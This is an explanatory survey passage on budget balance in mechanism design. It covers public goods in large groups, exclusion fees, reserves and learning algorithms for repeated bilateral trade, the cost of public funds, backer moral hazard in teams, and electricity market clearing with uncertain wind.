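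Payments fall short of the project's cost on average, so neither a backer who only breaks even nor a conversion from balance on average to balance in every outcome can help. To have the project built whenever it is efficient, a backer would have to pay practically all of the cost. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) attributes the failure to the bargaining power individuals have because each alone knows their own value. In a large group, a single report almost never changes the decision, so a person who understates their value saves money and loses almost nothing.

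The 100 people can still build the project in rare cases where 2v − 1 averages 0.25 per person, which means the group's average value is 0.625. The average of 100 uniform values is rarely more than 0.06 from 0.5, so even the best rule approves the project only about once in 60,000 times.

The same numbers apply to a pollution settlement. If each of 100 residents would suffer harm uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a plant would earn 0.75 per resident, the plant should almost certainly run. But any resident can claim harm of nearly 1, and the plant can't afford to pay everyone that much.

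### Projects whose cost does not grow with the group

So far the total cost has grown in proportion to the group. Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, show that the dividing line is a cost that grows like √n. When members' values are drawn independently from one common distribution, the most a group can raise grows no faster than √n. If the cost grows faster than that, the chance of building goes to zero at least as fast as √n divided by the cost. For a cost proportional to n, the chance therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√n, which improves on the slower rate of one over the fourth root of n that Mailath and Postlewaite had shown.

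If the cost grows more slowly than √n, a simple rule works. The group builds when its values add up to at least their expected total minus an allowance, and each person then pays the lowest value he or she could have reported without stopping the project. Honesty is a dominant strategy, and nobody loses by taking part. The allowance must grow faster than √n, or the group turns down too many good projects, and more slowly than √(n log n), or people have too little influence on the decision and pay too little. Between these limits, the budget has no average deficit once the group is large enough, and the share of the possible gain that is lost tends to zero, though more slowly than any power of n. The designer needs to know only the average value, not the whole distribution.

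The next table shows how likely a group with uniform values is to build a project that costs 1 in total and one that costs 0.25 per person. With ten or more people, building is efficient more than 99 percent of the time for both projects.

| People | Costs 1 in total, balance on average | Costs 1 in total, fixed shares | Costs 0.25 per head, balance on average | Costs 0.25 per head, fixed shares |
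|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 25% | 63% | 56% |
| 10 | 67% | 35% | 21% | 6% |
| 100 | 91% | 37% | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 3 trillion |
| 10,000 | 99% | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The columns for balance on average show the best result any rule can achieve, whether honesty must be a dominant strategy or only best on average. If it need only be best on average (Bayesian incentives), the group can do equally well with a budget that balances in every outcome. The columns for fixed shares show the best result without lotteries when honesty must be a dominant strategy, nobody may ever lose and the budget must balance in every outcome.

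For the project that costs 1 in total, the difference between balancing the budget on average and balancing it in every outcome grows with the size of the group. With fixed shares, the chance that all n values reach 1/n tends to 1/e, or about 37 percent, as n grows. A group of 10,000 therefore loses almost two thirds of the possible gain, even though the project costs only 0.0001 per person, because anyone who values it at less than that can stop it. A backer who breaks even on average removes nearly all of this loss.

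The group can also do without a backer if it accepts a weaker guarantee of honesty. Xi and Xie offer the usual conversion, which requires knowing the whole distribution, and a cruder method that doesn't, in which everyone shares any surplus or deficit equally. Equal sharing gives people a small reason to lie, but the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks faster than 1/√n.

### Values with a common cause

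The results of Rob and of Mailath and Postlewaite depend on independent types. Pesendorfer studies the case where a common cause affects everybody, such as a scientific finding about how harmful a pollutant is, and rules out large bets by assuming that residents can never pay anything. In large groups, a plant can then run whenever it should, with a budget that balances on average.

Suppose 100 people live near a plant that would earn 60. It harms each resident by 1 or not at all, and any share of harmed residents between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a harmed resident expects many others to be harmed too. Pesendorfer's scheme pays harmed residents about 18.3 each, but only if all 100 report harm. A harmed resident thinks this has a 2 percent chance of happening, so the promise is worth 0.36, which just covers the average harm from the plant. For an unharmed resident the chance is 0.02 percent,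 so a false claim is worth only 0.004. A small payment if nobody reports harm removes that incentive to lie.

The plant earns 36 on average and the residents receive 18. But when all 100 report harm, the scheme must pay them 1,830 even though the plant doesn't run. A government would have to cover that payment. If the plant's earnings must cover the compensation in every outcome, Pesendorfer shows only that the chance of running stays above zero in large groups. That is still better than with independent types, where the chance falls to zero even if the budget only has to balance on average.

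A common cause behind people's types matters more than the correlation between them. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, allow people to know a great deal about their neighbours' types as long as they learn almost nothing about the group as a whole. They consider anonymous rules, which depend on what people report but not on who reports it. As the group grows, the decision under any such rule stops depending on the reports. Voluntary bargaining then can't bring about a change that would make some people worse off, even if the budget only has to balance on average.

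They connect this with American oil fields, where one operator can extract oil more efficiently than many separate owners. By 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60 percent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent in Texas were not fully under joint operation. This history fits the theory but doesn't prove that private information caused the delay.

### Requiring everyone to pay

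If people can't opt out, the problem nearly disappears. Suppose a town knows that its residents' values for a project are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the project costs 0.25 per head. The town can build it and charge everyone 0.25. The budget balances exactly and nobody needs to report a value, although a quarter of the residents pay more than the project is worth to them.

The town does need reports if it is unsure whether the average value is above the cost per head. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studies this case, in which a shared shock moves everybody's values, and uses the pivotal mechanism. Everybody pays an equal share of the cost if the project goes ahead, and anyone whose report changed the decision pays extra. With a cost of k per head, person i can change the decision only if

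|θ_i − k| > |sum of (θ_j − k) over the whole group|

where θ_i is person i's value. The left side can't exceed a fixed limit, but in a large group the right side is usually large. Hellwig proves that the chance of any surplus goes to zero as the group grows, and so does the average surplus per head.

With uniform values, the hardest case is a cost of 0.5 per head, because the decision is then always close. With 100 people and a project that costs 50, there is a surplus about 14 percent of the time, and it averages 0.58 over all cases. With 10,000 people and a project that costs 5,000, there is a surplus 1.4 percent of the time, and it averages 5.8 over all cases. So the average total surplus grows like √n, while the average surplus per head falls like 1/√n.

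A designer who knows the distributions can avoid even this surplus with a version of the expected externality mechanism, which Hellwig extends to shared shocks. Without that knowledge, an efficient rule that treats more than two people alike cannot balance exactly, so a small and rare surplus remains. But if residents can refuse to take part after learning their values, the efficient rule runs a deficit again, and an outsider must cover it.

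### Keeping out those who don't pay

People can be excluded from some public goods, such as parks, television channels and databases. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) studies such goods when their cost grows with the population. A person who understates how much he values the good risks losing access to it, whatever his influence over the decision to provide it.

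In large groups, a fixed fee is nearly as good as the best possible mechanism. The organiser announces the fee, provides the good if the fees cover the cost, and admits only those who pay. Each person has a dominant strategy of paying when their value exceeds the fee, nobody ends up worse off, and there is never a deficit.

If values are uniform between 0 and 1, a share 1 − p of people will pay a fee of p, which raises p(1 − p) per head. A fee of 0.2 raises 0.16, and four people in five get in. If the good costs 0.16 per head, the average gain is 0.32 per head, compared with 0.34 if everyone could use it. If it costs 0.24, the fee has to be 0.4, and the average gain is 0.18, compared with 0.26. No fee can raise more than 0.25 per head, so a good that costs more than 0.25 but less than 0.5 is not provided, even though it would be worth having. In practice, the fee must be slightly higher than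 in these examples because the number of people who pay varies by chance.

Exclusion is wasteful because serving one more user costs nothing. Norman notes that the scheme is not optimal if a government can compel everyone to take part or if outside money is available.

### Using people's feelings about each other

The results so far assume that people care only about their own payoff. Daske and March (*Efficient incentives with social preferences*, 2024) suppose that each person also cares, positively or negatively, about what the others get, and that nobody else knows exactly how much. They prove that any group of three or more can then make efficient decisions with exact balance, Bayesian incentives and voluntary participation after learning their types, even if types are independent.

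Their mechanism adds a side game to the main decision. In a simple version, two players are each equally likely to be selfish or to be altruists who value the other's money half as much as their own:

| Reports | Payments |
|---|---|
| Both selfish | Each pays 1 |
| Both altruistic | Each receives 1 |
| One of each | The altruist pays the selfish player 2 |

A selfish player who reports honestly gains 0.5 on average, and would lose 0.5 by lying. An altruist who reports honestly loses 0.5 in money but values the other player's gain, so the game is worth 0.25 to her, while lying would be worth −0.25. The payments average zero, so a third person can cover the imbalance in return for a small fee from each player. All three then expect to benefit, although the game produces nothing. Multiplying the stakes can make the benefit large enough for everybody to accept the main decision as well.

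The third person is essential because, with two people and exact balance, whatever one pays the other receives. Each cares more about their own money than the other's, so each would have to expect to receive money on average, but they can't both do so.

Daske and March acknowledge that an organiser could run the side game with no project at all and collect as much as he liked in fees, since people would keep agreeing to larger stakes. This requires players to be risk-neutral, able to pay any amount and as concerned about the payments in the game as about anything else. If their feelings towards each other vary only slightly, the stakes have to be very high. Daske and March see a modest version of the game in real fundraisers, where a prize for the best-dressed guest draws in people who might otherwise stay at home and let others pay.

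## Balancing over many trades

If a backer uses one account for many trades, the account only has to balance at the end of the sequence. This requirement is weaker than balance in every outcome but stricter than balance on average, because an account that balances only on average may still end below zero.

### A reserve for a thousand pairs

Under the threshold mechanism from the running example, a pair trades when v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and the backer's balance on each trade is 1/2 − (v − c). The gap g = v − c has density 1 − g, so the balance per pair has a mean of zero and a variance of

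∫ (1/2 − g)² (1 − g) dg = 9/1024, with g running from 1/4 to 1

The standard deviation is therefore 3/32, or about 0.094. For N independent pairs, the total has a standard deviation of (3/32)√N and is close to normally distributed, so it falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean only one time in a hundred. A reserve of about 0.22√N therefore covers the final shortfall with 99 percent probability. The gains from trade exceed those at a fixed price of 1/2 by 1/64 per pair.

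| Pairs | Reserve | Reserve per pair | Extra gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.022 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.007 | 15.6 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 0.002 | 156 |

With fewer than about 200 pairs, the reserve is larger than the extra gains. The scheme can still be worthwhile, because on average the whole reserve remains at the end, and its only cost is what the money could have earned elsewhere. For 100 pairs, the reserve is 2.2. At 5 percent interest, holding it for a year costs 0.11 and helps produce gains of 1.6. The difficulty is finding someone with that much to set aside.

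An account that must never be overdrawn needs a slightly larger reserve, about 0.24 √N, because the chance that it dips below a given level at some point is about twice the chance that it ends below that level.

The square-root growth depends on the pairs being independent. Suppose instead that each year is either good for all buyers or bad for all buyers, with equal probability. In a good year every buyer's value is uniform between 1/2 and 1, and in a bad year between 0 and 1/2. Over all years each buyer's value is still uniform between 0 and 1, so the backer still breaks even on average. But the backer loses an average of 1/96 per pair in a good year and gains the same amount in a bad one. With 1,000 pairs, it loses 10.4 on average in a good year, and it needs a reserve of about 18.5 for a 99 percent guarantee, which is more than the extra gains. Adding more pairs in the same year doesn't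 help, because the average loss in a good year grows in proportion to N.

### Planning for a surplus

Instead of holding a reserve, a designer can set prices that aim for a small surplus. Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Curating an Event*, study an organiser who pays speakers with private costs out of fees from sponsors with private values, and who wants the best possible event. The organiser posts a price to each participant. Suppose the target budget is B and no single payment can exceed B/k. The organiser chooses prices that spend (1 − ε)B and raise (1 + ε)B on average. Payments on each side are independent, so their totals rarely stray far from these averages, and the chance that either side misses its target is at most

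e^(−ε²(1 − ε)k/12)

The organiser gives up roughly a share ε of the event's quality in return. With a margin of 10 percent, this formula guarantees a 99 percent chance of avoiding a deficit only if no payment exceeds about 1/7,000 of the budget. The formula is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that a limit of 1/270 would be enough.

The same idea works for the threshold mechanism. If pairs trade only when the gap is at least 0.27, and the buyer pays c + 0.27 while the seller receives v − 0.27, the backer gains about 0.007 per pair on average. With 1,000 pairs, an account that starts empty ends below zero less than one time in a hundred, although it may be overdrawn in between. The extra gains over a fixed price fall from 15.6 to 11.8, including an average of 7.1 that stays in the account until somebody hands it out. With 100 pairs, the threshold would have to be about 0.32,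 and the extra gains would almost vanish.

### Learning the right price

These calculations assume that the designer knows how values are distributed. A platform that matches riders with drivers, or guests with hosts, may have to find good prices by trial and error.

Researchers model this as T rounds. In each round, a new buyer and a new seller arrive, and the platform offers one price to the seller and another to the buyer. The pair trades if both accept. Regret is the total gain from trade that the best single price in hindsight would have produced, minus the total the platform achieved. A no-regret algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

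The most demanding version assumes nothing about the traders' values, which may follow any sequence at all. If the platform can never lose money on a trade, no algorithm can then achieve no regret. An example shows why. Divide the prices from 0.4 to 0.6 into thirds, and let a coin toss choose the first pair:

- a seller with cost 0 and a buyer with value 0.467, or
- a seller with cost 0.533 and a buyer with value 1.

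In the first case, the next pair comes from dividing the bottom third in the same way, and in the second case from dividing the top third. The interval keeps shrinking, and some price inside all the intervals would have let every pair trade, for a gain of about 0.5 each time. But no single price would let both of the possible next pairs trade. A platform that has to balance every trade therefore misses half the gains, even if it knows the pattern and sees all past values.

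A platform that may lose money on some trades can offer the seller 0.533 and charge the buyer 0.467, so that either pair will trade. It loses 0.067 in the first round, and each later loss is a third of the one before, so its total loss never exceeds 0.1. It can earn enough to cover this in advance by offering the seller 0 and charging the buyer 0.4 until one pair trades. This takes two rounds on average, so the platform misses an average of one trade.

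Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance*, showed that this works in general. They require global budget balance, meaning that the platform's total profit over all T rounds must not be negative. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithms have a regret of T^(1/2) if the platform learns both traders' values after each round, and T^(3/4) if it learns only whether they traded. Over a million rounds, regret is 1,000 in the first case and about 32,000 in the second.

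Learning from yes-or-no answers alone is slow because they don't reveal how much a trade was worth. Random prices avoid this problem. The chance that both traders accept a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 equals their gain from trade, so the share of pairs who accept random prices estimates the average gain. *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest* (Ma, Song and Tong, 2026) uses this method and a refinement of it for particular prices.

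### Earning first, then spending

The algorithm for yes-or-no feedback has two phases. The platform first collects profit by charging buyers more than it pays sellers, choosing prices so that the gains it forgoes are about as large as the profit. It then spends the profit by setting prices that lose a little money.

A rough count explains the exponent 3/4. Suppose the range of prices is divided into K equal steps. In the second phase, the platform offers the seller the top of a step and charges the buyer the bottom, so a pair trades whenever any price within the step would have suited both. The platform loses 1/K on each trade, or up to T/K in all. It may also cause some trades in which the buyer's value is below the seller's cost, but each of these wastes at most 1/K. To learn the average gain on one step to within 1/K, the platform needs about K² trials, so testing all K steps takes about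 K³ rounds. K³ equals T/K when K is T^(1/4), so the subsidy, the waste and the number of testing rounds are each about T^(3/4).

*Tight Regret Bounds for Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (2025) proves that no algorithm can improve on this regret rate under global budget balance by more than logarithmic factors. A platform can give up profit to produce extra gains from trade, but those gains are too small to lower the rate further. If buyers' and sellers' values are independent draws from fixed distributions, the rate improves to T^(2/3).

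Lunghi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2025), in *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation*, proved that a platform allowed to end with a deficit of T^β can reduce its regret to T^(1 − β/3), for any β between 3/4 and 6/7. No algorithm can do better with the same deficit, and a deficit above T^(6/7) does not reduce regret further.

Their method uses fewer, wider steps, so there are fewer to test. A wasteful trade can happen only if both traders' values fall inside the step. For a typical step the chance of this is about 1/K, so the average waste is about 1/K² per round. If the algorithm finds a step that contains both values too often, it splits that step in two. With K = T^(1 − β) steps, the subsidy is T/K = T^β. Once β exceeds 6/7, the waste outweighs what the platform saves on testing.

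For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the exchange looks like this:

| Permitted deficit | In money | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| T^(4/5) | 63,100 | 25,100 |
| T^(6/7) | 139,000 | 19,300 |

A platform without outside money already achieves the regret in the first row. On these rough figures, a subsidy of 139,000 recovers about 12,300 in gains, or one unit of gains for every eleven of subsidy. The traders receive the subsidy, so it isn't lost, but if raising the money wastes more than about 9 percent of it, the subsidy isn't worth paying.

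Ma and colleagues asked whether interest on the platform's own profits could replace the subsidy. In their scheme for arbitrary sequences of values, the platform earns a profit of 1/T, waits for compound interest to turn it into T, and then runs the subsidised algorithm. If the interest rate per round is at least T^(−20/21), the regret falls to T^(5/7), the same as with the largest useful subsidy. This result concerns very long horizons. With a million rounds, the account has to grow by a factor of a trillion, which takes about 570 years at 5 percent a year. If values come from a fixed distribution, the account only needs to grow by a factor of about 2.7 over the whole horizon, which takes some 20 years at the same rate.

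### A higher standard of comparison

Regret against the best single price may be too easy a test for a platform that can move money between rounds. Suppose that in half of the rounds the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is 0.48, and in the other half the cost is 0.52 and the value is 1. Any single price allows at most one kind of pair to trade, so the average gain is at most 0.24 per round. If the platform offers the seller 0.52 and charges the buyer 0.48, every pair trades, for a gain of 0.48 per round, but the platform loses 0.04 each time. It can cover this loss by offering the seller 0 and charging the buyer 0.48 in one round out of seven. The budget then balances on average, and the average gain is 0.446, which is 86 percent more than with the best single price.

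Bernasconi and colleagues proved that such mixtures can produce up to twice the gains of the best single price. For arbitrary sequences of values, no algorithm can match the best mixture. Ma and colleagues showed that without interest, an algorithm can guarantee half of the mixture's gains but no more.

Lunghi, Piccinato and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Benchmark for Online Bilateral Trade*, found that an algorithm can learn the best mixture if each pair's values come from the same unknown distribution and that distribution isn't too concentrated at any point. Their algorithm has regret of T^(3/4), so learning the best mixture is no slower than learning the best single price. If values can cluster on exact points, every algorithm fails on some distribution. For example, a platform that charges 0.49 instead of 0.48 loses every buyer with a value of 0.48, and it doesn't know in advance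 where such values lie.

### When the same two people keep trading

A mechanism can also fund itself if the same buyer and seller trade repeatedly, because a trader who refuses to pay a fee loses the gains from all later trades. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of money next period. Suppose the traders in the running example draw new values every period and use the Groves rule with a fee of 1/12 each. Neither can lose more than 1/12 today, and each expects to gain 1/12 in every later period. Those later gains are worth δ/(1 − δ) × 1/12 today, so both traders stay if δ is at least 1/2. Athey and Miller prove that if δ is below 1/2, no efficient rule with dominant-strategy incentives can balance on average and keep both traders willing to take part.

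If honesty only has to be best on average, the traders don't need a backer. The converted payments leave each type's expected gain unchanged, so traders who know only their own value are willing to stay under the same condition, and the impossibility theorem for a single trade no longer applies. They might still want to leave after hearing each other's reports. If they split the surpluses and deficits a backer would have absorbed, payments balance exactly and no honest trader loses more than 1/4, so an honest trader never wants to leave if δ is at least 3/4.

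If the mechanism must have dominant strategies and balance exactly in every period, patience doesn't help in the running example. Athey and Miller found that the best the traders can do is repeat the fixed price of 1/2.

A backer who covers efficient trade with unchanging fees runs into a different problem. The account follows a random walk, which sooner or later exceeds any limit. Athey and Miller therefore design an account with fixed upper and lower bounds, and rules that depend on how full it is:

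- When the account is nearly empty, the traders trade only if the gap is large, and they never withdraw money.
- At moderately low levels they trade efficiently and pay in more than they take out, on average.
- At higher levels they also trade efficiently, but take out more than they pay in.
- When the account is nearly full, they skip a trade and withdraw a lump sum.

Honesty is a dominant strategy within each period, and the bank that holds the account expects no profit or loss. For the running example the results are:

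| Rule | Discount factor | Share of first-best gains | Average account | Largest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | any | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded account | 0.67 | 90.1% | 1.7 | 2.65 |
| Bounded account | 0.95 | 98.9% | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Bounded account, always efficient | 0.95 | 100% | 18.8 | 29.7 |

The traders must hold collateral equal to the average account. At a discount factor of 0.95, all their future gains from trade are worth only 3.3 today, which is less than the collateral. They keep the collateral, but many pairs of traders wouldn't have that much. The last rule removes the final 1.1 percent of inefficiency but needs an account more than four times as large. Both rules assume that the traders don't collude to drain the account.

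### Values that change slowly

A trader whose value rarely changes learns a lot today about future trades, which makes efficient trade harder to fund. *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade* (Skrzypacz and Toikka, 2015) gives an exact condition. Each buyer type and each seller type expects some total gain from trade over the whole relationship. Efficient, voluntary trade without subsidy is possible if and only if the lowest buyer expectation and the lowest seller expectation add up to at least the average total gain.

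Suppose that each trader in the running example keeps the same value from one period to the next with probability γ, and otherwise draws a new one. The gloomiest types are a buyer with a value of 0 and a seller with a cost of 1, and their condition works out as

δ ≥ 1/(2 − γ)

If γ is zero, the traders need a discount factor of 1/2, as before. They need 0.67 if γ is 0.5 and 0.91 if γ is 0.9. If values never change, no amount of patience is enough, and the traders face the same problem as in a single trade.

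Trading more often doesn't necessarily help, because both δ and γ move closer to 1 as periods get shorter. In this example, efficient trade is possible only if new values arrive at a higher rate than the traders' discount rate. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a trader's value has to change more than once every 20 years on average.

When values change slowly, the backer may also want to leave partway through. If γ is 0.5 and the buyer has just reported 1 and the seller 0, the next period's expected gain from trade is 0.54 instead of 0.17. Under the Groves rule, the expected deficit that fees have to cover equals that gain, so with fixed fees the backer would want to leave. Lamba therefore introduces interim budget balance, which requires that the backer's expected profit from then on be nonnegative after every history. His simplest mechanism charges fees that depend on last period's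 reports and then runs the Groves rule.

Lamba proves that with Bayesian incentives, any trading rule that works under interim budget balance also works with exact balance in every period, while both traders remain willing to continue. So a backer who can walk away doesn't make any more trading rules possible, as long as each trader sees the other's past reports but not the current one. If traders can find out each other's current value before reporting, or never see past reports, a backer can make efficient trade possible in cases where it is impossible under exact balance.

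### Any group, over any number of periods

*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) extends exact balance from trade to any sequence of group decisions. It starts with plain Groves payments in every period, which run large deficits. If people's private information evolves independently, the mechanism can instead pay each person for the change that their latest report makes to the others' expected future value. Before the report arrives, the others expect this change to average zero, whatever they have reported themselves, so they can pay for it without affecting their own incentives, much as in the expected externality mechanism. Participants who are patient enough will also stay without a binding contract.

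As in the single-period version, some participants may gain by colluding. In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, Csóka, Liu and colleagues describe an alternative that also makes efficient decisions and balances the budget. Each person can guarantee themselves a particular expected payoff by being truthful, whatever the others do, and these payoffs add up to the largest total the group can expect. If the people outside a coalition are truthful, they still get their guaranteed expected payoffs, so the coalition can't increase its own expected total.

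## What a regulator gives up by requiring balance in every state

When an account runs over many trades, a backer or a bank can cover a deficit on one trade with a surplus from a later one. A regulator who requires balance in every state gives up this option and has to close each gap between receipts and payments as it appears.

Take the rule from the trading example in which a pair trades if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, the buyer pays c + 1/4 and the seller receives v − 1/4. With v = 1 and c = 0, the payments fall short by 1/2. There are five ways to deal with such gaps:

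| Way to close the gap | Average gain from trade | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An outside backer covers it | 0.141 | The backer can lose 0.5 on one pair, and the traders can collude against it |
| Fewer trades, at a fixed price of 1/2 | 0.125 | 1/64 of gain per pair |
| A charge on a bystander | 0.141 | Someone who gets nothing from the trade can lose 0.5 |
| Weaker incentives, as in the midpoint game | 0.141 | Each trader must predict the other correctly |
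| More risk for the traders | 0.141 | A seller can lose 0.42, and honesty is best only on average |

The fixed price is the only option that lowers the average gain. But the figures are based on the assumptions that nobody minds risk, everyone knows the correct odds and outside money costs nothing to raise. Each of the other four options depends on at least one of these assumptions.

The bystander is a backer whose payments the regulator counts in the budget. Like a participant whose type everybody knows, he can absorb any imbalance without giving anyone a reason to lie. He breaks even on average, so someone who doesn't mind risk would accept the role, while others would have to be paid or compelled to take it.

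The last row uses the conversion from balance on average to balance in every outcome. For buyers with values v of at least 1/4 and sellers with costs c of at most 3/4, the buyer pays the seller 7/64 + (v² − c²)/2 whether or not they trade. A seller with a cost of 0.75 who meets a buyer with a value of 1 must therefore sell for 0.33.

### The cost of public money

A government that backs the mechanism pays with taxes, and raising taxes wastes resources, as Vickrey noted. A subsidy of one unit therefore costs society 1 + λ units, where λ is the waste per unit raised. Economists call 1 + λ the marginal cost of public funds.

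Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built this cost into the theory of regulation. In their model, a regulator may pay a monopoly, but the payments are socially costly. The regulator therefore lets the firm charge more than its marginal cost, so that customers cover part of what taxpayers would otherwise pay. In the simplest case

markup as a share of the price = λ/(1 + λ) × 1/(elasticity of demand)

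If λ is 0.3 and a price rise of 1 percent cuts demand by 2 percent, the markup is 11.5 percent of the price. If λ is zero, the price equals marginal cost and the treasury pays any costs that revenue doesn't cover. A ban on subsidies gives the same formula, with λ replaced by whatever number makes the firm break even.

The same reasoning shows when to subsidise trade and when to restrict it. In the running example, a trade adds v − c to the gains and 2(v − c) − 1 to the budget. If a unit in the budget is worth λ more than a unit in a trader's pocket, the trade is worth having when

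(v − c) + λ(2(v − c) − 1) ≥ 0

which means that v − c must be at least λ/(1 + 2λ).

| λ | Smallest gap at which they trade | Average subsidy | Average gain from trade | Gain after the cost of taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.163 | 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.188 | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.333 | −0.025 | 0.123 | 0.148 |

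As λ rises, the best rule changes gradually from subsidising trade to restricting it. At λ = 0.5 the regulator wouldn't subsidise trade even if the law allowed it, so requiring balance on average doesn't reduce the gain. At λ = 0.3 the requirement reduces the gain by 0.002 per pair, which is less than 2 percent. Above 0.5 the regulator would rather tax the traders, and the last column includes the relief to other taxpayers.

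The cost of raising public money is a much weaker argument for requiring balance in every state. Under the rule with a gap of 1/4, deficits average 1/48 per pair, and so do surpluses. If the surpluses replace other taxes, they save as much in tax costs as the deficits add. If the treasury instead covers every deficit with taxes and spends the surpluses on something worth exactly their face value, the deficits waste λ/48 per pair, where λ is the waste per unit of tax raised. That exceeds the 1/64 lost under a fixed price only if λ is above 0.75.

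The cut-off is lower for a regulator who can choose only between subsidising every efficient trade and fixing the price at 1/2. The subsidy costs 1/6 per pair and raises the gain by 1/24, so it is worth paying only if λ is below 0.25.

### A backer with a stake in the outcome

A backer's income depends on what the participants do, so the backer may want them to do the wrong thing. The standard example involves hidden effort instead of hidden values. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that if a team's members can't observe one another's effort and always share out exactly what they produce, no sharing rule leads everyone to put in the efficient amount of effort. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) fills in the gaps in the proof.

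If output falls by one unit, nobody can tell who worked less. To deter everyone from working less, each member's pay has to fall by a full unit, so total pay for n members has to fall by n units. With a balanced budget, total pay can fall by only one unit. The Groves rule runs a deficit for the same reason.

Suppose two partners produce an output equal to their combined effort, and an effort of a costs a partner a²/2. The efficient effort is 1 for each partner, which gives an output of 2 and a joint gain of 1. If they split the output equally, each partner gets only half of what he adds, so each chooses an effort of 1/2 and the joint gain is 3/4.

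A backer can restore the efficient effort. Each partner receives 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise, and the backer keeps the rest. If one partner works fully, the other gains 0.4 by doing the same and can't gain anything by doing less. (They could also both do nothing, because neither would reach the target alone.)

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, pointed out that the backer has an incentive to undermine this arrangement. The backer receives 0.2 if the partners succeed but 1.9 if one of them cuts his effort to 0.9, so it can offer that partner a bribe of 1 to slack. He then ends up with about 0.6 instead of 0.4, the backer has 0.9 instead of 0.2, and the other partner receives nothing for his work. Eswaran and Kotwal use this to explain why supervision is more common than schemes that break the budget, even though such schemes would avoid the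 cost of supervision.

Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, notes that the problem affects any incentive scheme with an unbalanced budget, including those that ask people to reveal their demand for public goods. Gaynor works out when the backer can cheat and designs a payment that removes the backer's reason to cheat.

In the trading example, the backer earns money when the gap between v and c is below 1/2 and loses money when it is larger. If the backer could make the trades with larger gaps fall through, it would earn 1/48 per pair instead of nothing. One pair in eight would lose a trade, but those trades produce 59 percent of the gains. A backer paid a flat fee has no such motive, but it also has no financial reason to check whether the traders have agreed on false reports.

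Such agreements are most likely among people who know one another. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, study people who work on a project one after the other, share information that the person paying them lacks, and can collude. They can't afford large payments to each other, so they can't always undo an unfavourable division of the money by bargaining. The payer can therefore influence what they do by choosing how to divide the money.

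A team can also do without a backer if its members are risk-averse. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, considers a "massacre" contract, which fines all but one randomly chosen member when output is low. That member receives the fines, so the budget balances. The lottery adds no deterrence for risk-neutral members, because their average loss is still only a share of the missing output. For risk-averse members, the risk itself is a deterrent. Rasmusen shows that this contract achieves the first best in more cases than any other balanced contract. If output depends only on effort and everyone works, the lottery never takes place.

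### Electricity markets with uncertain wind

Researchers have measured the cost of balance in every state most carefully for electricity markets. A market operator buys power from generators and sells it to consumers, usually in two stages. The day before, it sets a schedule and a price for each hour. When the hour comes and it knows how much wind there is, it adjusts the schedule at a real-time price. A generator that produces less than its schedule buys back the difference at that price.

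Operators usually base the day-ahead schedule on a single forecast and keep plants in reserve in case it is wrong. Under stochastic clearing, the operator assigns probabilities to several wind scenarios and chooses the schedule with the lowest expected cost, including the cost of adjusting to each scenario.

Revenue adequacy, which corresponds to the budget constraint, means that the operator doesn't run a deficit. Cost recovery, which corresponds to the participation constraint, means that no generator earns less than its running costs. Either can hold on average or in every scenario. These models generally assume that firms bid their true costs, so the conflict between the two properties comes from decisions made before anyone knows how much wind there will be, not from private information.

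*A Stochastic Electricity Market Clearing Formulation with Consistent Pricing Properties* (Zavala, Kim and colleagues, 2015) proves that its version of stochastic clearing provides both properties on average. It also argues that clearing on a single forecast distorts day-ahead prices, making them differ from the average real-time price and giving some firms an unfair advantage.

An average guarantee is little comfort to a plant that loses money most of the time. Kazempour, Pinson and Hobbs (2018), in *A Stochastic Market Design With Revenue Adequacy and Cost Recovery by Scenario*, give a small example with a demand of 200 MW and three conventional plants:

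- a cheap plant with 50 MW, at a cost of $10 per MWh
- a medium plant with 110 MW, at $25
- a flexible plant with 100 MW, at $35, the only one that can adjust its output in real time

A wind farm will produce 50, 22 or 10 MW. The schedule with the lowest expected cost has the flexible plant sell 40 MW the day before at $28 and then buy back whatever the wind supplies. If the wind farm produces 50 MW, the real-time price is zero, and the plant produces nothing and keeps $1,120. If it produces 22 or 10 MW, the real-time price is $35, and the plant loses $280.

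| | Strong wind (20%) | Medium wind (50%) | Weak wind (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost: flexible plant's profit | $1,120 | −$280 | −$280 | $0 |
| Lowest expected cost: consumers pay | $5,600 | $5,600 | $5,600 | $5,600 |
| No loss in any scenario: flexible plant's profit | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
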